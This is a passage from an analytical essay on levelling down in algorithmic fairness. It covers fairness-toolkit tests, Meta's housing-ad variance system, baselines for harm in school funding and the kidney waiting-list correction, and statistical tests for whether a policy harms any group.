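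The shape of the frontier depends on the information the algorithm receives. The information is group-balanced if A has a lower error than B under the algorithm that is best for A, and B has a lower error than A under the algorithm that is best for B. It is skewed towards B if B has the lower error under both algorithms.

Balance can arise when the same fact means different things in different groups. Frequent changes of address might be a good sign in high-income borrowers, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign in low-income borrowers, who move after evictions. Skew is likely when the data are more accurate for one group, such as a hospital's richer patients.

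If the information is balanced, every move along the frontier lowers one group's error and raises the other's. A narrower gap between the two errors cannot justify a proposal that raises both, because some other algorithm would do at least as well on each group's error and on the gap, and better on at least one of the three.

If the information is skewed towards B, the agency can again start by moving from the algorithm that is best for B to the one that is best for A. Group A then has the lowest error that the information allows, but its error is still higher than B's. Narrowing the gap further raises B's error without lowering A's, and it will usually raise A's too unless the algorithm can tell the groups apart.

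Liang and colleagues illustrate skew with a score that can be high or low. An algorithm that follows the score makes errors for 25 per cent of one group, called B here, and 33.3 per cent of the other. The remaining rows follow from their figures.

| Rule | Error, A | Error, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the score for everyone | 33.3 | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| Toss a coin for a random half of people and follow the score for the rest | 41.7 | 37.5 | 4.2 |
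| Toss a coin for everyone | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Follow the score for A, and toss a coin for a random third of B | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Add information that makes A as predictable as B | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0 |

Following the score is the best rule for both groups. An algorithm without access to group membership can make more mistakes about B only by relying less on the score, which also means more mistakes about A. Closing the gap between the groups this way makes the score useless.

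If the algorithm has access to each person's group, it can ignore the score for some of B and keep following it for A. This is pure levelling down, because A's error stays the same, B's rises by 8.3 points, and nobody gains. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that when the information reveals group membership, the group with more errors has its lowest possible error everywhere on the frontier, so the gap narrows only through more mistakes about the other group.

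The last row avoids any loss. An agency is forced to harm someone only if it insists on narrowing the gap with the information it already has. It could instead accept the remaining gap until it has better data on A, or spend part of its budget collecting that data. The law may also restrict what information it can use. California and Michigan, for example, do not allow college admissions to use group identity. Liang and colleagues suggest that a college under such a ban might prefer to drop test scores altogether if it cared enough about equality, even though the scores help predict success in every group.

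Better information can also free up capacity. If the clinic had 75 appointments and gave 15 of them to people who turned out to be healthy, it could redirect ten of those to group A by identifying patients in need more accurately. A's coverage would rise to 60 per cent, as it would under equal division, and B would keep all 40 of its appointments.

### Tests of fairness software

In an early test of fairness methods, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the beginner's example from Fairlearn, a popular toolkit, on American census records, once for each of three fairness measures. They made the decision trees deeper than the guide suggests so that the models could treat men and women differently. Each time, the group with the lower rate gained and the group with the higher rate lost. A method from IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360, produced the same pattern. Some of that toolkit's other code samples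 did not narrow the gap even on the training data.

Those runs could not show whether the men's loss was necessary, a question that the test of minimum rate constraints settled.

In image recognition, fairness methods often harmed every group. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained models on photographs of celebrities and varied the strength of a penalty for treating men and women unequally. As the penalty narrowed the gap in true positive rates (recall), it lowered accuracy for the group with the worst results. Across the methods they tested, narrowing the gap typically reduced accuracy for all groups, and the group that had been ahead lost the most.

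They explain this by splitting each group's error into three parts. Noise (N) comes from disagreement about the correct label, bias (B) from the model's inability to fit the data, and variance (V) from applying to new cases what the model learned from a particular sample. For groups 1 and 2, the gap is

|N₁ + B₁ + V₁ − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|.

A large image model fits its training photographs almost perfectly, so its bias is close to zero. Each photograph usually has only one recorded label, so there is no measured disagreement between labels. The remaining term is the difference in variance between the two groups, |V₁ − V₂|, which can't be seen in the training photographs. A method that enforces equal error rates on those photographs finds almost nothing to correct, because the error rate is already near zero for every group.

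Such methods can still narrow the gap on new photographs by damaging the model. A model that guesses at random, for example, easily achieves equal true positive rates. Researchers usually reported only overall accuracy and the size of the gap, so losing some accuracy to narrow the gap looked like a reasonable trade. Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy for the worst-off group, which would reveal the damage.

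They also showed that the damage was avoidable. They used photographs held back from training to identify the group with the worst results, then generated artificial photographs of its members. This was the only method they tested that improved accuracy for disadvantaged groups.

### Is reducing bias a zero-sum game?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested whether the same thing happens with tables of records, which are closer to what an allocating agency uses. They applied eight methods to five data sets about income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and health care, using four types of model. This gave 32 tasks with two groups each and 12 with groups defined by two characteristics at once, such as sex and race. They ran each method 20 times on each task. The table counts the statistically significant changes in the 256 combinations of method and two-group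 task.

| | Rose | No clear change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, privileged group | 19 | 104 | 133 |
| Selection rate, unprivileged group | 164 | 84 | 8 |
| True positive rate, privileged group | 19 | 107 | 130 |
| True positive rate, unprivileged group | 142 | 103 | 11 |

Unlike the image models, these methods usually helped the group that was behind. One common method, which gives some training records more weight than others, raised the unprivileged group's average selection rate from 34.8 to 38.5 per cent and lowered the privileged group's from 48.9 to 44.6 per cent. The results were similar for groups defined by two characteristics. The least privileged group's selection rate rose in 57 of 84 combinations and fell in 4, while the most privileged group's fell in 41 and rose in 15.

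The difference between images and tables fits Zietlow and colleagues' explanation. The models in Chen and colleagues' study still made errors on about 9 per cent of their training records, so the methods that enforced equality on those records had errors to adjust.

Chen and colleagues' next experiment suggests that one group's gain did not depend on the other's loss, although they call the pattern zero-sum. They applied MirrorFair, which they regard as the best available method, only to the unprivileged group and kept the original model's decisions about everyone else. Compared with applying MirrorFair to everyone, this made no difference to the unprivileged group's selection rate in 31 of the 32 tasks and raised it in one. It raised the privileged group's rate in 19 tasks and lowered it in one. Accuracy was about the same. The gap in selection rates was wider in 16 tasks, as one would expect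 when the original decisions about the privileged group stand.

This is close to the clinic test, because it holds one group's outcome steady and looks for a better outcome for the other. By that test, most of the privileged group's loss was avoidable, provided the agency can make more favourable decisions. The one-sided version raised the overall selection rate by an average of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the standard version. Chen and colleagues describe the one-point difference as marginal.

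The one-sided version raises the share of people selected by 3.3 percentage points over the original model. If the original model selected 40 per cent of people, an agency switching to the one-sided version would need about 8 per cent more places. The standard version would need about 6 per cent more, so neither would fit within a fixed supply like the clinic's 60 appointments. The one-sided version looks much more attractive for a court predicting who will reoffend, because the court has no fixed number of favourable decisions to hand out.

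### Meta's housing advertisements

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought online advertisements to test outside the laboratory whether the system Meta introduced under its housing settlement levels down, as Upturn had warned it could.

Meta's Variance Reduction System compares each group's share of a housing advertisement's showings with that group's share of all the advertisements Meta recently showed to the eligible audience. "Variance" here is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If men and women each received 50 per cent of all recent showings but received 40 and 60 per cent of the housing advertisement's showings, the variance is 10 per cent. The system reduces the variance by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids in the auctions that decide which advertisement a person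 sees.

The settlement required variance by race to be no more than 10 per cent for 81 per cent of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 showings. Imana and colleagues criticise this target on two further grounds. It counts showings instead of people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by gender. It also counts large and small advertisements equally. Using a sample of political advertisements as a stand-in, they calculated that Meta could meet the 81 per cent target while leaving out advertisements that accounted for about 79 per cent of all showings, though they do not claim that Meta did so.

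For the main experiment, they ran 36 pairs of campaigns. They tested each of six advertisements (a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product) for race and for gender, with three audiences for each test. They declared one copy in each pair as a housing advertisement, which switched the system on, and ran the other without that label. None of the advertisements was really about housing, because Meta can reject housing advertisements that do not carry the label. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

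The system worked by Meta's own measure. Variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10 per cent in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5 per cent. Variance by gender was already below 5 per cent in 15 of the other 18 pairs, so there was little to correct.

However, across the 36 pairs of advertisements, the average number of people reached fell by 9.82 per cent, and the average cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02 per cent. These are largely two measures of the same effect, because both copies had the same budget.

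Imana and colleagues looked at who lost that access in the six comparisons for the hair product, which Meta ordinarily showed disproportionately to Black users and women. In four, both groups saw less of the advertisement when the system was on. In a fifth, one group lost substantial exposure without a corresponding gain for the other. These results come from a corrected version of the paper, as the original contained miscalculated figures for men.

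They then tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among four separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the result with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, dividing the budget reached more people in each racial and gender group, at a lower cost per person. Much of the lost access under Meta's system was therefore avoidable. Advertisers often do not know the race of the people in their audience, but Meta already estimates it for its own system and could divide budgets for them.

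Imana and colleagues also recommend requiring that the system not reduce the number of times an advertisement appears. This resembles Baumann's proposal to fix the total, and somebody would have to pay for it. At present, the advertiser pays higher prices and some people no longer see the advertisement. If Meta bore part of the cost, the same advertising budget could reach more people.

Meta also chose to apply the system to employment and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not cover, but there it did much less to equalise access. In a smaller test, the hair advertisement went to Black users 60 to 65 per cent of the time without the system and 43 to 44 per cent with the housing label. With an employment or credit label, the figure was 55 to 60 per cent, so variance stayed above 10 per cent.

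The experiment was small. Imana and colleagues showed the two copies in each pair to different audiences so that the copies would not bid against each other, but other advertisers may have competed harder for one audience than for the other. All the audiences came from North Carolina's voter records. Meta does not report the race of the people who see an advertisement, so the researchers chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from their location. Small campaigns for golf and hair products may also behave differently from a landlord's campaign with a large budget.

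The variance figures are also partly circular. Outsiders cannot see Meta's target shares, so Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average results of the campaigns with the system switched on. Those campaigns were bound to look close to a target calculated from their own average. The estimate is still plausible, because it put Black users at 42 per cent of the audience, close to the 43 per cent found in a separate check of how many people on the lists had Meta accounts.

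Dividing the budget equally among groups does not guarantee that each sees the advertisement equally often, so the method might not meet the settlement's targets. The trial compared divided budgets only with Meta's system, not with ordinary delivery, so it cannot show whether every group would have seen the advertisements at least as often as before Meta intervened.

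## Worse off than what? The choice of baseline

The clinic in the previous section has 60 appointments a month and gives 20 to group A and 40 to group B, although 50 people in each group need one. Last year it gave 24 to A and 36 to B. Suppose a nurse is leaving. If the clinic does nothing, it will have 45 appointments and divide them in the same proportion as now, 15 to A and 30 to B. With a new booking system, it would have 54, with 22 for A and 32 for B. Would the new system harm anyone?

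| Baseline | A | B | Change for A under the new system | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each group has now | 20 | 40 | +2 | −8 |
| What each would have without the new system | 15 | 30 | +7 | +2 |
| Last year's allocation | 24 | 36 | −2 | −4 |
| A just allocation (here, equal shares of the 54) | 27 | 27 | −5 | +5 |

The system harms group B on the first baseline, nobody on the second, both groups on the third and only group A on the fourth. The appointments are the same in every row, so "harm" has no definite meaning until the clinic chooses a baseline.

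Researchers who study individual harm have reached the same conclusion. Scauda and colleagues call harm "inherently relative" and measure it from the policy already in use. Beckers and colleagues build the baseline into their definition as a default, d. If a person ends up at level u and some alternative would have put them at u′, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

Someone who gets 50 and could have had 60 suffers a harm of 5 if the default is 55, and no harm if it is 50. The choice of default also matters in an example with a mild and a drastic treatment. Jonathan Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment and find that the mild one harms nobody. Beckers and colleagues compare all three options at once and find that the mild treatment harms 16 per cent of patients, because a fifth of patients die on it and the drastic treatment would have cured four fifths of them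 if the two work independently.

### What each baseline leaves room for

What people have now is observable, but a constraint that uses it as the baseline counts appointments lost when a nurse leaves as harm caused by the booking system. The second baseline, what people would have had without the new policy, avoids this mistake, and Bynum and colleagues use it in their school study. However, nobody can observe this baseline if the agency adopts the policy, and an agency can manipulate it. For example, a city that announces a cut of 20 appointments and then restores 15 can present the result as a gain for everyone.

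Last year's allocation is the easiest baseline to audit because it is recorded in the accounts. It usually measures the resource rather than people's outcomes, so a group's outcomes can worsen even if it keeps its whole grant.

The baseline also determines how much freedom an agency has. If the clinic has C appointments and group k's baseline is bₖ, a plan that harms no group exists only if

Σₖ bₖ ≤ C

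With 54 appointments, the agency cannot meet the first or third baseline, because each totals 60. The second totals 45, which leaves nine appointments to distribute. The just allocation totals 54, so if it is the baseline, it is the only plan that passes. The constraint then requires equality rather than limiting how the agency pursues it, and an agency that can't reach equality immediately must either allow a tolerance or break the rule.

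### Plans and unfair advantages

The main argument for using what people have now as the baseline is that they have planned around it. Families move house for a school, and schools sign contracts with teachers. Losing something you have relied on can be worse than never having had it, because you may have given up other options to get it. This argument doesn't depend on the original allocation being fair, since people make plans around unfair allocations too.

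The main argument against a status quo baseline is that the present allocation may be the product of injustice. Suppose the education authority spent decades sending its best teachers to group B's schools because it cared less about group A. A do-no-harm constraint that starts from the present then protects B's lead, and the more the authority favoured B, the higher the floor B is now guaranteed. Even Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is a classic defence of property against redistribution, protected only justly acquired holdings and called for the rectification of past injustice. A status quo baseline also invites a mistake that the legal scholar Cass R. Sunstein attributed to American courts in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). He argued that they had once treated the existing distribution of wealth as if it were natural, so that only changing it looked partisan.

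A just baseline is difficult to set because people disagree about justice. The clinic's equal division is based on the assumption that equal need is all that counts. Someone who thought sicker patients should come first would choose another baseline and count different people as harmed.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they support protecting people for different lengths of time. Reliance is a reason to give people notice and time to adjust, and perhaps to compensate them. This reason weakens as people get the chance to make new plans, so it is a poor reason to protect an unfair advantage permanently.

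### Hold-harmless rules in school funding

Governments have long used hold-harmless rules in school funding, which guarantee each recipient all or most of its earlier grant. Suppose a state divides a budget of 100 equally between two districts with 50 pupils each. Enrolment then falls to 40 in the first district and rises to 60 in the second.

| | Grant, first district | Per pupil | Grant, second district | Per pupil |
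|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50 | 1.00 | 50 | 1.00 |
| First district keeps its grant | 50 | 1.25 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Equal funding per pupil | 40 | 1.00 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Grants follow costs | 46 | 1.15 | 54 | 0.90 |

Suppose enrolment falls by a fifth in one school district and rises by a fifth in another. If both keep last year's grants, neither district loses money, but funding per pupil in the second falls by a sixth. If funding follows the pupils, the first district loses a fifth of its grant, but funding per pupil does not fall in either district. Whether either rule does harm therefore depends on whether the baseline is a district's total grant or its funding per pupil.

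The last row accounts for fixed costs, the usual defence of hold-harmless rules. A school that loses a fifth of its pupils must still heat the whole building, and a class that shrinks from 25 to 20 still needs a teacher. If each district has fixed costs of 30 and spends a further 0.4 on each pupil, keeping the same standard costs 46 in the first district and 54 in the second. An immediate cut to 40 would therefore damage the first district's schools. But a district can reduce its fixed costs after a few years by closing a building or merging classes.

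The largest American example is Title I-A, a federal programme worth $18.4 billion in 2026 that supports schools with many children from poor families. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Determining Grants Under Title I-A of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act* (2026), a district is guaranteed 85 per cent of its previous year's grant if fewer than 15 per cent of its children count as poor under the formula, 90 per cent if the share is between 15 and 30 per cent, and 95 per cent if it is higher. The guarantee applies separately to each of the programme's four formulas, and only if Congress provides enough money to honour it. A district must usually still qualify for a grant under a formula to receive that formula's guarantee, although one of the four protects districts for four years after they stop qualifying.

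As a do-no-harm constraint, this has a negative tolerance and a baseline that moves every year. If a district's grant was $1 million and the formula now gives it $600,000, the grant falls to that level in the tenth year under a 95 per cent floor and in the fourth year under an 85 per cent floor. The poorest districts, which have the 95 per cent floor, therefore get the most time to adjust.

The money for these guarantees comes from other districts. Suppose three districts share a budget of 100. The formula gives them 30, 33 and 37, and their floors are 40, 32 and 20. Raising the first district to 40 leaves 60 for the other two, and dividing that in the formula's proportions gives the second only 28.3. The state must then raise the second to its floor of 32, which leaves 28 for the third. The third district gets nine less than its formula amount, even if poverty is rising fastest there.

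Education Week (2019) described this chain reaction in real Title I calculations. Raising one set of districts to their floors pushed another 517 below theirs, and correcting that pushed down 22 more. By the end, many districts with rising poverty that had initially qualified for more money received no increase. But in *Analysis of the ESEA Title I-A Allocation Formulas* (2018), the Congressional Research Service estimated that hold-harmless floors and minimum grants for small states together give relatively large gains to those they protect and impose relatively small losses on everyone else. That helps explain why such rules last, since those who gain notice the effects more than those who lose.

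Hold-harmless rules can also keep new information from changing allocations. In 1997, while the government was checking new estimates of child poverty, Congress voted to protect existing grants, and Education Week (1997) called the officials' decision about the new data "almost moot". Mary Jean LeTendre, who oversaw the programme, defended the protection because it "makes for smooth continuity for most". Continuity is a benefit, but so is sending money to where poor children now live. All4Ed's *Title I of ESEA* notes that Congress has never moved existing money from one of the four formulas to another, and that if it did, the floors would reduce the short-term effect.

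Pennsylvania went further, and from the early 1990s generally guaranteed each of its 500 districts the full dollar amount of its previous main state subsidy, however many pupils had left. A 2016 law introduced a formula that takes account of enrolment, poverty and local wealth, but applied it only to money added after the 2014–15 school year. Shrinking districts, many of them rural, kept grants meant for pupils they no longer had, while growing ones, including poor cities such as Reading and Allentown, received less than the formula would have given them.

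The state's Basic Education Funding Commission considered ending the guarantee in 2015, but warned that 320 districts would be badly hurt and could not replace the money. In 2021 Governor Tom Wolf proposed sending the whole subsidy through the formula and adding $1.15 billion so that no district would lose, but the legislature did not agree. That sum is a fair estimate of the cost of correcting the allocation without cutting any district's funding. In 2023, in *William Penn School District v. Pennsylvania Department of Education*, a state court held the school funding system unconstitutional. The court was mainly concerned with the system's dependence on local wealth, not with the hold-harmless rule.

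The federal rule is easier to defend than Pennsylvania's because it gives districts time to adjust before the formula alone sets their allocations. Pennsylvania's guarantee has no end date, so it keeps protecting districts long after they could have adapted.

### Giving back time on the kidney waiting list

In 2023 the American transplant system tried to give Black kidney patients the waiting time they would have had in a fairer past. Patients who need a kidney from a deceased donor join a national waiting list, where longer waiting time brings higher priority. Patients not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. For more than two decades, a widely used formula raised that estimate for Black patients, so their kidneys appeared healthier than they were.

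*Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022) gives the example of a patient who scores 22 with the racial adjustment and 19 without it. The patient gets no waiting time under the adjusted score, but would already have started accruing it under the unadjusted one. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for the list, banned the adjustment in July 2022. From January 2023 it required every kidney transplant programme to search its Black candidates' medical records and backdate their waiting time to when they would have qualified under a race-neutral formula.

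A study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues found that 21,119 candidates had gained waiting time by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years (HealthDay, 2026). Of these candidates, 7,484 received a kidney during the study. Some credits were large enough to move people straight to the top of the list (Organ Donation Alliance, 2023).

Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit, which surprised Khazanchi, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). One possible reason is that doctors did not diagnose some of them with kidney disease until their kidneys had failed. Another is that some hospitals had more resources to search for old results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* covered 274 eligible patients at one hospital. Only 109 gained time, while 104 lacked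 the laboratory records needed to prove where they would have stood without the race-based calculation, so a just baseline was of little use to them.

### What happened to everyone else

The correction took no waiting time away from anyone. But priority depends on having more waiting time than others, so everyone a credited candidate overtook lost a place. If the number of kidneys had been fixed, each extra transplant for one group would have meant one fewer for another.

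The number was not fixed. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compares the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after it, which include most of the corrections. The last two columns cover people who joined the list in the year before and the year after the ban.

| | Transplants before | Transplants after | Share before, % | Share after, % | Deceased-donor kidney within a year, before, % | After, % |
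|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20,998 | 21,843 | 42.6 | 40.0 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| Black | 13,993 | 16,488 | 28.4 | 30.2 | 23.7 | 26.9 |
| Hispanic | 9,695 | 10,903 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| Asian | 3,621 | 4,144 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 18.0 | 21.3 |

White patients received 845 more transplants than before, but about 1,400 fewer than if they had kept their old share of the larger total. Whether they were worse off therefore depends on the baseline. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the policy, because other things were changing too, such as White patients' share of new registrations, which fell by about as much as their share of transplants.

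Khazanchi and colleagues came closer to the no-policy baseline by looking for a break in each group's trend when the correction began. Transplants rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Among everyone else, the estimated rise was 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Rates then drifted down equally fast in both groups, so the later decline does not show that Black candidates lost their relative gain. ConsultantLive also reports no significant change for non-Black candidates when the researchers counted only kidneys from deceased donors, which are the ones the list distributes.

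In a commentary on the study, the physician L. Ebony Boulware wrote that the findings suggest the correction did not harm people of other races. That is a reasonable reading of the averages, but not proof. Other candidates outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one, so with a fixed supply, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would mean a loss of only about 2.4 per 1,000 for the others. A finding of "no significant change" does not by itself exclude a loss of that size. Some individuals also very likely waited longer because a kidney went to someone with restored time.

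### Losing a place held by mistake

A patient moves from tenth to eleventh in line because someone behind them gained two years of credit. The patient is worse off than they were yesterday, or than they would be if nobody had made the correction. But they are no worse off than if the list had used the right formula all along, because they would always have been eleventh.

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) distinguishes setting back someone's interests from wronging them. Moving a patient down a waiting list for a kidney can seriously set back their interests without necessarily wronging them. If a bank credits your account with someone else's money and later takes it back, you have less than before, but you have no right to keep the money. Your best complaint is that you relied on the bank's figure. Patients also rely on their place in the queue. Someone near the top may turn down a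 poor-quality kidney because they expect a better offer soon, and they would have a fair complaint if the list then changed without warning.

The bank comparison works only if the corrected list is right, and a partly corrected list may not be. When the transplant network's committees debated the policy, some members objected to giving credit to patients already on dialysis. They argued that these patients might have lost waiting time because of a late referral rather than the formula, and that doctors refer patients of every race too late. Suppose our patient would have been seventh if a doctor had referred them on time. The correction moves them from three places too low to four, so it makes them worse off even when measured against the just baseline.

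I do not think this makes the correction wrong. No transplant programme could undo every past mistake at once, and leaving the formula's victims where they were would have continued a known error that harmed identifiable people. But correcting one injustice can deepen another, so someone who lost a place deserves an answer to their complaint, even if the person who overtook them was entitled to move ahead.

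### Zero-sum places in court

Several Black patients have sued over the old formula. Caulder's *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia allowed a veteran's discrimination claim to proceed against the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that has long run the waiting list. The Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reports that in the same month a judge in Los Angeles was considering whether a case against UNOS and the Cedars-Sinai hospital could go ahead on behalf of thousands of patients. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* notes that UNOS, seeking to be dropped from one proposed class action, has argued that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate the scores.

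These plaintiffs measure their loss against the place they would have held under a race-neutral formula. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) confirms that only candidates registered as Black can receive the credit, so a candidate of another race who lost a place to the correction could bring the opposite complaint. That candidate would probably cite *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

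Harvard argued that race could help an applicant without ever counting against one, just as a preference for good musicians does not penalise everyone else. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected this argument for the majority. He wrote that "[c]ollege admissions are zero-sum", so an advantage for some applicants comes at the expense of others. He cited a lower court's finding that Harvard's use of race had reduced the number of Asian American students it admitted by 11.1 per cent.

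That figure compares Harvard's policy with admissions that ignore race. If the baseline is what applicants had at the time, the policy took nothing away, because Harvard had used it for decades. Under that baseline, the Court's ruling threatened a loss, mainly to Black and Hispanic applicants. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting in the North Carolina case, used history as the baseline. She imagined a white applicant who would be the seventh generation of his family to graduate from the university and a Black applicant who would be the first, and asked why the university should ignore the reason for the difference.

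The majority still allowed governments to use race to remedy specific, identified instances of illegal discrimination. The kidney correction resembles such a remedy more closely than Harvard's policy did, because it restores time that a particular patient lost under a particular formula, and the hospital must document the loss. The parties to the patients' lawsuits dispute whether the old formula was unlawful. Federal policy has meanwhile become less favourable to any use of race. The conservative magazine The Federalist (2026) reported that in June 2026 the agency that runs Medicare removed equity provisions from a separate kidney programme and stated that transplant decisions should follow medical criteria, not race.

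Roberts's remark is true when we compare two ways of filling the same number of places. But the number of places can grow, as the supply of kidneys did, so a change in how they are filled need not leave anyone with less than before.

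## Whether data can show that no group is harmed

After choosing a baseline, an agency still has to find out whether a plan would push any group below it. The algorithm checks only predicted outcomes, so a plan can satisfy the constraint and still leave a group worse off if the predictions are wrong.

Optimisation makes it more likely that a group will lose despite a prediction that it won't. The constrained plan that Bynum and colleagues computed for New York's schools gave students of two or more races a predicted change of zero, the lowest the constraint allowed. If a model overestimates as often as it underestimates, a group with a predicted change of zero has about an even chance of losing. The chance is probably higher, because the algorithm searches an enormous number of plans and tends to pick one whose prediction errors make it look acceptable.

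### How large a gain rules out a loss

Suppose an authority tries a policy on 200 randomly chosen members of a group and compares them with 200 others who stay under the old policy. The success rate is near 25 per cent in both cases. The standard error measures how far the estimated difference typically lies from the true one because of who happened to be chosen:

SE = √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points

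The estimated gain must exceed 1.645 standard errors, or about 7.1 points, to rule out a loss with 95 per cent confidence. With a lower threshold, a policy with no effect would pass more than one time in twenty. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so with 20,000 people under each policy a gain of about 0.7 points is enough. Most of the predicted changes in New York were smaller than that.

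A real study would be less precise than these figures suggest, because whole schools receive a policy and students at the same school tend to have similar results. If each school has 20 members of the group and the correlation between schoolmates' results is 0.05, the standard error for 200 people rises from 4.3 points to 6.0, and the required gain rises to about 10.

### Who bears the burden of proof

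The agency must decide whether to adopt a policy even when the data do not settle whether it harms any group. It can adopt the policy only if the data show that no group loses, or adopt it unless the data show that some group loses. The table applies both rules at 95 per cent confidence.

| People under each policy | Estimated gain that rules out a loss, points | Chance of ruling out a loss if the true gain is 3 points | Chance of detecting a true loss of 5 points |
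|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.1 | 17% | 31% |
| 2,000 | 2.3 | 71% | 98% |
| 20,000 | 0.7 | over 99% | over 99% |

If the agency requires proof of no harm, results for the smallest groups can block almost any change. A policy that raised everyone's success rate by three points would fail the test for the smallest group 83 per cent of the time, and everyone, including that group, would miss the gain. If the agency instead blocks a policy only when there is proof of harm, small groups are the least protected. It would fail to detect a five-point loss 69 per cent of the time in the smallest group, but only 2 per cent of the time in the middle-sized group.

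An agency may want to use finer groups to catch losses that a broad average hides. Finer groups make the dilemma worse, because splitting a group into two equal halves raises the standard error for each half by about 41 per cent.

A negative tolerance makes the first rule easier to pass, because the data then have to rule out only losses larger than the tolerance. But even with a tolerance of −2 points, a policy that changes nothing has an 80 per cent chance of passing only if about 5,800 members of the group are under each policy. The agency could set a looser tolerance for small groups, but the rule itself would then give those groups weaker protection.

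Demanding proof of no harm is most justified when a loss would be severe and permanent. If the agency can reverse a policy quickly, approving it by mistake does less harm, while refusing it by mistake may deprive every group of a benefit for years.

### Testing many groups

An agency that tests seven groups for harm at the 5 per cent level will often find harm where there is none. If the policy has no effect on anyone and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one group appears harmed is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent. With 14 groups, the chance is 51 per cent.

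A common correction divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests. With 200 people from a group under each policy, the agency would then count the group as harmed only if the estimated fall exceeded 10.6 points, instead of 7.1. This reduces false alarms but further weakens the protection of small groups.

An agency that demands proof of no harm for every group does not need this correction. A policy that harms some group can pass only if that group's test is wrong, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time however many other groups there are. But this rule can also reject good policies. If each of seven groups has an 80 per cent chance of passing and the tests are independent, all seven pass only 21 per cent of the time.

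### Guarantees built into the algorithm

Some algorithms take this uncertainty into account when they choose a policy. An early one is RobinHood, which Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, designed to learn from records of past decisions. The user writes each requirement as a quantity that must not exceed zero. Their definitions concern fairness, but a do-no-harm constraint also fits this form:

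gₖ(π) = η − (μₖ(π) − μₖ(baseline)) ≤ 0

Here μₖ(π) is group k's expected outcome under policy π. RobinHood uses one part of the data to find a promising candidate and the rest to calculate an upper confidence bound on each gₖ. If every bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the agency can keep its existing policy. The probability that RobinHood returns a policy that breaks a requirement stays below a limit the user sets.

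The width of the bounds depends heavily on how they are calculated. Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any outcome with a known minimum and maximum, gives a margin of 8.7 points for a success rate measured on 200 people. A method that assumes the average is roughly normally distributed gives 5.0 points. The safer Hoeffding bound therefore produces "no solution" more often.

Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on a tutoring system, loan approvals and predictions of reoffending. The algorithm found fair policies that performed about as well as those of competing algorithms. But its guarantee covers only the requirements the user specifies. If the user requires only a small gap between groups, RobinHood can ensure with high confidence that the gap is small and still return a policy that makes the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

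The guarantee also limits only how often the method returns a harmful policy, so a large share of the policies it returns can still be harmful. Suppose 100 agencies each test one policy, and 90 of the policies slightly harm some group while ten help everyone. If the harmful policies pass 5 per cent of the time and the good ones half the time, then on average 4.5 harmful policies and five good ones will pass, so nearly half of those that pass will be harmful.

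Later work has tried to make such methods more practical. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025), which deals with gaps between groups' rewards, argues that RobinHood's trial-and-error search is hard to apply to large data sets with many variables. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) address the loss of statistical power when an algorithm has thousands of policies to choose from. They aim to improve one outcome while protecting others, which they call guardrails. These guardrails are outcomes rather than groups, but an agency could define one for each group by counting only that group's successes.

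One study used a trial of text messages at a large technology company, with 2,949 candidate policies. To be acceptable, a policy had to keep at least as many users as the baseline policy without raising the cost of messages by more than half. Correcting for every combination of policy and outcome would make the margin of error more than three times as wide as for a single test. Splitting the data avoids that correction but leaves fewer people for the final test.

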